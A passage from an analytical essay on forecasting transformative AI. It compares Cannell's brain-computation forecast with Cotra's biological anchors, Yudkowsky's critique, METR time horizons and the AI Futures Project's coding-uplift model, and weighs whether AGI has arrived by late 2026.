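Pretraining on varied text is the most likely source of breadth in today's models. OpenAI describes pretraining as creating a model's abilities, often unexpected ones, and later methods as drawing them out. On this account, reinforcement learning makes a model much better at using the abilities it already has but does less to widen their range.

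The early record fits this fairly well. In 2025 Anthropic's Sholto Douglas told Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that reinforcement learning had been shown conclusively to work mainly in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Software followed later, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large programming jobs when the result is easy to check. AI does less well on software that depends on a clever idea at the start, because it can't produce such software through a long series of small improvements.

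But some of the gains have spread to unfamiliar tasks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have rules that no model has seen before, and OpenAI's models went from near zero to a perfect score on them within eight months. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves made a large difference, so computation at the time of use can help a model learn more, at least within one game. The games have definite goals, however, so success at them is weak evidence of ability on open-ended tasks.

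Progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to see, because most benchmarks leave them out. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent acceleration in the ECI in April 2024. Reinforcement learning could have caused this acceleration while improving performance very little on office work, where it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

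The general factor in Krakauer's data weakened as companies turned to reasoning models, as we would expect if the new methods improved some abilities more than others. This evidence is weak, for the reasons given earlier. OpenAI's falling loss doesn't answer the question either, because OpenAI measured it on computer code. A model could get much better at predicting code without learning more about how to comfort a friend or run a shop.

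## Can cumulative optimisation power forecast transformative AI?

In a 2022 post, Cannell assumed that AI is limited mainly by a shortage of computation, and extrapolated the trend in the largest training runs to estimate when they would pass the P of each animal's brain.

| Brain | P (operations) | When Cannell expected AI of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Mid-1990s |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 2012 to 2016 |
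| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2016 to 2024 |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 2026 to 2032 |

A system as capable as a given brain will probably arrive between the year the first projects approach that brain's total cumulative optimisation power and the year most large projects exceed it. A training run far below that total has almost no chance of producing such a system, and the chance rises as runs go further above it. Cannell put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 75 per cent, after allowing for things that might go wrong.

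The windows for the roundworm and the honey bee had already closed when Cannell wrote, and most of the raven's had passed, so only the human window was much of a prediction. The honey bee window has some independent support from Guille Costa, cited in Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, who concluded that AI could probably do the most impressive things bees do. But Karnofsky also describes GPT-3 as slightly smaller than a mouse's brain, while P puts it above a raven. Karnofsky was comparing size alone, and P also counts the length of training.

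Cannell named three things that could defeat the forecast. The first was a sudden end to Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Cannell thought this would hardly matter, because Nvidia's next chips could already deliver 10²⁵ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The second was that the human brain might have some special design that computation can't replace. The third was that companies might stop short of full generality because it was too risky for them, for example if the public came to sympathise with human-like AI and see its commercial use as slavery. Cannell expected this to delay AGI by years, not decades.

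### Moravec and the biological anchors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They did, but human-level AI did not follow. The estimate covered the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. Cannell's billion seconds of learning at Moravec's speed comes to 10²² operations, a total that the Minecraft program VPT exceeded in 2022.

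In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the computation needed to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.

The lifetime anchor is closest to Cannell's P. It counts a human brain's computation from birth to age 32. According to Epoch AI, Cotra first put this at about 10²⁷ FLOP, then raised it to about 10²⁸, partly because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gets only 10²⁴ by multiplying 10¹⁵ operations a second by 10⁹ seconds. Cannell's 10²⁵ lies between these figures.

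The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Astral Codex Ten gives the calculation as 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ operations. The calculation treats every animal as a tiny worm because worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent and the evolution anchor 10 per cent. Most of the weight went to three anchors based on training a brain-sized network. These differ in their "horizon", which is roughly how much processing the network has to do before it gets useful feedback. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, and the probability of it arriving before 2030 was about 8 per cent.

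A simple calculation shows how much the choice of anchor matters. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. At constant growth from mid-2020, the largest runs would reach each anchor in about these years:

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
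|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2038 |

Switching from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor adds 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. Both columns put the distant anchors too early, because spending can't keep multiplying for ever. Cotra capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

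The growth rate matters about as much as the anchor. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 article changed the anchors' weights and several other inputs, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the retrospective puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Cotra had based the estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

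Cannell did not foresee this either, and the forecast has no separate term for better algorithms. Cannell's date was earlier mainly because the target of 10²⁵ is far below most of Cotra's.

### Do brains tell us anything about dates?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that forecasts of this kind don't work, whichever biological number they use. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at that level of knowledge. We can plot only the first on a graph, and being wrong about either of the others ruins the forecast.

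Yudkowsky compares computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation very differently, so Yudkowsky sees no more reason to expect the amounts of computation to match.

A second argument concerns algorithms. If better methods only halved the computation required every two or three years, as Cotra assumed, programmers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo with eight to sixteen times its computation. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train such networks, however much computation they had.

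Karnofsky replied that the anchors are more useful for estimating a rough latest date than for picking the exact year. If a developer can afford to build AGI by an expensive method, somebody will probably have built it by that method or a cheaper one. Karnofsky also thought the energy analogy would be worth taking seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had become insect-like at about an insect's wattage, since roughly that pattern had held for computation.

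Yudkowsky answered that a method needing a lot of compute sets a latest date only if it works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so nobody has tested exactly what he described. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective judges that no paradigm shift has upset Cotra's method so far. It also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI would probably come before 2050 by some route.

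Karnofsky's defence works better for Cotra than for Cannell. Cotra's evolution anchor is so large that it may well exceed what AGI needs, but Cannell's 10²⁵ can't be an upper limit because developers have reached it without getting AGI.

### Past the human total

Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, a quarter of the human total, some months before Cannell's post. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used about 10²⁵ FLOP by Cannell's estimate. The largest training runs therefore matched the human total about three years before the human window opened. By 2025, Grok 4 had used 50 times the human total.

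GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, vision and long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test. Cannell had said that AGI might need new algorithms as well as scale, and his window allowed several years between the first large run and success, so this result doesn't refute him. But it does show that the date when training runs reach a brain's total is a poor guide to when AI will match that brain. The gap could be three years or thirty, and P can't be used to estimate it.

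AI has since done things that no person had managed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until, near the end, the model was far ahead of him. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

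A proof is the clearest case of a task with a checkable answer, so this is much stronger evidence of capability than of generality. There is also some evidence from open-ended work. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight problems in AI research. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best expert attempt on each problem.

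The training runs for most of the 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, less than ten times Cannell's human total. That looks close for a 2022 forecast whose figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, though some of the match is luck. If algorithms keep getting six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2028, less than a third of the human total. The human total won't change, so the two figures can agree for only a few years.

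### Robots and learning on the job

Cannell expected robots to lag behind. A robot has to carry its own power supply and cooling, and affordable, capable bodies are hard to build. Cannell estimated that the chips that fit inside a robot can read from memory at a few hundred gigabytes a second, roughly the rate of a honey bee's brain. A data centre could control the robot remotely, but that would create new problems.

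AI's trouble with household work shows that the lag is real. The lag also makes the raven window harder to accept. A raven flies, hides food and raises young, and no AI system could do all of that by 2024. VPT's success at Minecraft supports the claim only if we ignore most of what a raven uses its brain for.

People and language models also differ in how they learn from experience. Cannell's human total covers 32 years in which a person's synapses keep changing with experience, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within one session, which GPT-4 could not do, but a new employee also improves over months by dealing with the same customers and correcting recurring mistakes. A model that keeps a file of notes can do some of this, but whether it can do enough to count as human-level depends on the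 job.

### The economic forecast

To check the date, Cannell worked out how many chips AGI would need to replace half of the American workforce. With one top-end chip per artificial worker, it would need about 60 million. If the chips became obsolete in two years, Nvidia would have to sell 30 million a year, for about $300 billion. Its data-centre revenue was then about $10 billion a year and growing by 80 per cent annually. At that rate, it would reach $300 billion around 2028.

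Revenue grew even faster. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). At that rate, data centres bring in about $430 billion a year, well above Cannell's figure and roughly two years early.

But AI has not replaced half of the workforce. Cannell's calculation assumed about $10,000 per chip, so if chips cost more, the same revenue represents fewer artificial workers. Companies also buy chips to train models and run experiments, and because they expect profits later. Nvidia's revenue is good evidence that investors believe something like Cannell's forecast, but much weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

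Cannell also used an economic model in which world output would double between 2022 and about 2028. That requires growth of about 12 per cent a year, compared with a historical average of around 3 per cent, and actual growth has not come close to that rate.

Even very capable AI may take a long time to change the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became useful for them, and suggests 10 years for AI, which has spread faster so far. AI might also speed up its own adoption. If the 10-year guess is right, AGI in 2030 would transform the economy around 2040. A forecast of AGI for 2030 could then be correct, while a forecast of transformative AI for 2030, judged by its economic effects, would be a decade too early.

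### Has AGI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI had reached human-level intelligence. If they are right, Cannell's forecast of AI "roughly as intelligent/capable as Homo Sapiens" has been met. Cannell's post gives no test for that level of capability, so it can't be used to settle whether the forecast has come true.

The answer changes with the definition of generality.

| Standard | Met by December 2026? |
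|---|---|
| Matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks (Levels of AGI, "Competent") | Arguably, depending on which tasks count |
| Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown; long-term memory is the main doubt |
| Can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | No; ARC Prize does not claim it |
| Could replace half of the workforce (Cannell's economic sketch) | No sign of it yet |
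| Changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution (Cotra) | No |

Aguilera Briones found the same pattern in the evidence from 2024 and 2025. Progress since then has strengthened the claim more under definitions based purely on task performance than under the others, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives almost no evidence about whether a system can learn a trade over several months.

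Supporters of the claim reasonably point out that no person can do everything either. Most adults could not prove even a minor theorem, and we still call them generally intelligent. But people are alike in ways that AI systems are not. Almost any adult can learn to cook, look after a child and remember a colleague's name, so someone who can't do mathematics still has a wide range of abilities. A system that can do mathematics but none of these things lacks different abilities, and whether that matters depends on our purpose in calling a system "general".

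The definition also affects how much we can learn from Cannell's forecast. Cotra's model gave about a 10 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2031, and Cannell gave a 75 per cent probability of AGI by 2032. If we treat the two as the same event, its arriving by then would favour Cannell's forecast by more than seven to one, and its not arriving would favour Cotra's by between three and four to one. People who disagree about whether it has arrived will therefore draw opposite conclusions about which forecast did better.

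### Forecasting from what AI can do

Another way to forecast is to extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do instead of their training computation. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records how long skilled people take. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

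By early 2026, the best models' horizons were approaching one day, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, and METR's test was running out of long tasks. METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Estimates beyond a day still depend on a few dozen tasks, so success on two or three of them can change a model's horizon a lot.

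Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a typical extrapolation. It assumes that horizons double every 170 days, and finds that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in about four years, or around 2029. That is about 8.6 doublings, which would take less than three years at 120 days each. The date also depends on the choice of month-long tasks, which Redwood Research picked as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially.

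Time horizons have an advantage over P because they measure results, so they automatically reflect better algorithms and longer reasoning. But they are narrower, because METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with results that can be scored. Redwood Research points out that AI is much worse at building software in small steps when many parts run at once or the program depends on difficult algorithms, so a single time horizon hides large differences even within software.

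Astral Codex Ten takes progress in time horizons as evidence against Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. I think this confuses two kinds of horizon.

 

Cotra's horizon is how much thinking a model does in training before it gets feedback, while METR's is the length of the task the model completes. Karnofsky explains that a model trained only to write the next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. Success on day-long tasks could therefore mean that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra expected.

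### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, combines several measures of performance. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is much narrower than AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

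In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date in spring 2028.

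Today's uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimate theirs at 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to the second half of 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to about 2030. Although uplift minus one differs by a factor of 75 between these estimates, the dates differ by only about two and a half years, because exponential growth quickly closes the gap. An error in the doubling time would matter more if today's uplift were low.

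The group also extrapolates time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this reassuring, since he guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The group acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

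The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a good deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the mid-2026 update moved it slightly earlier again. These dates now all assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, so a government that slowed them down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

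This model still links effective compute to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. But the group calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its dates for the Automated Coder fall within Cannell's window for human-level AI, although the group derives them by measuring how useful AI has become, without estimating how much a brain computes.
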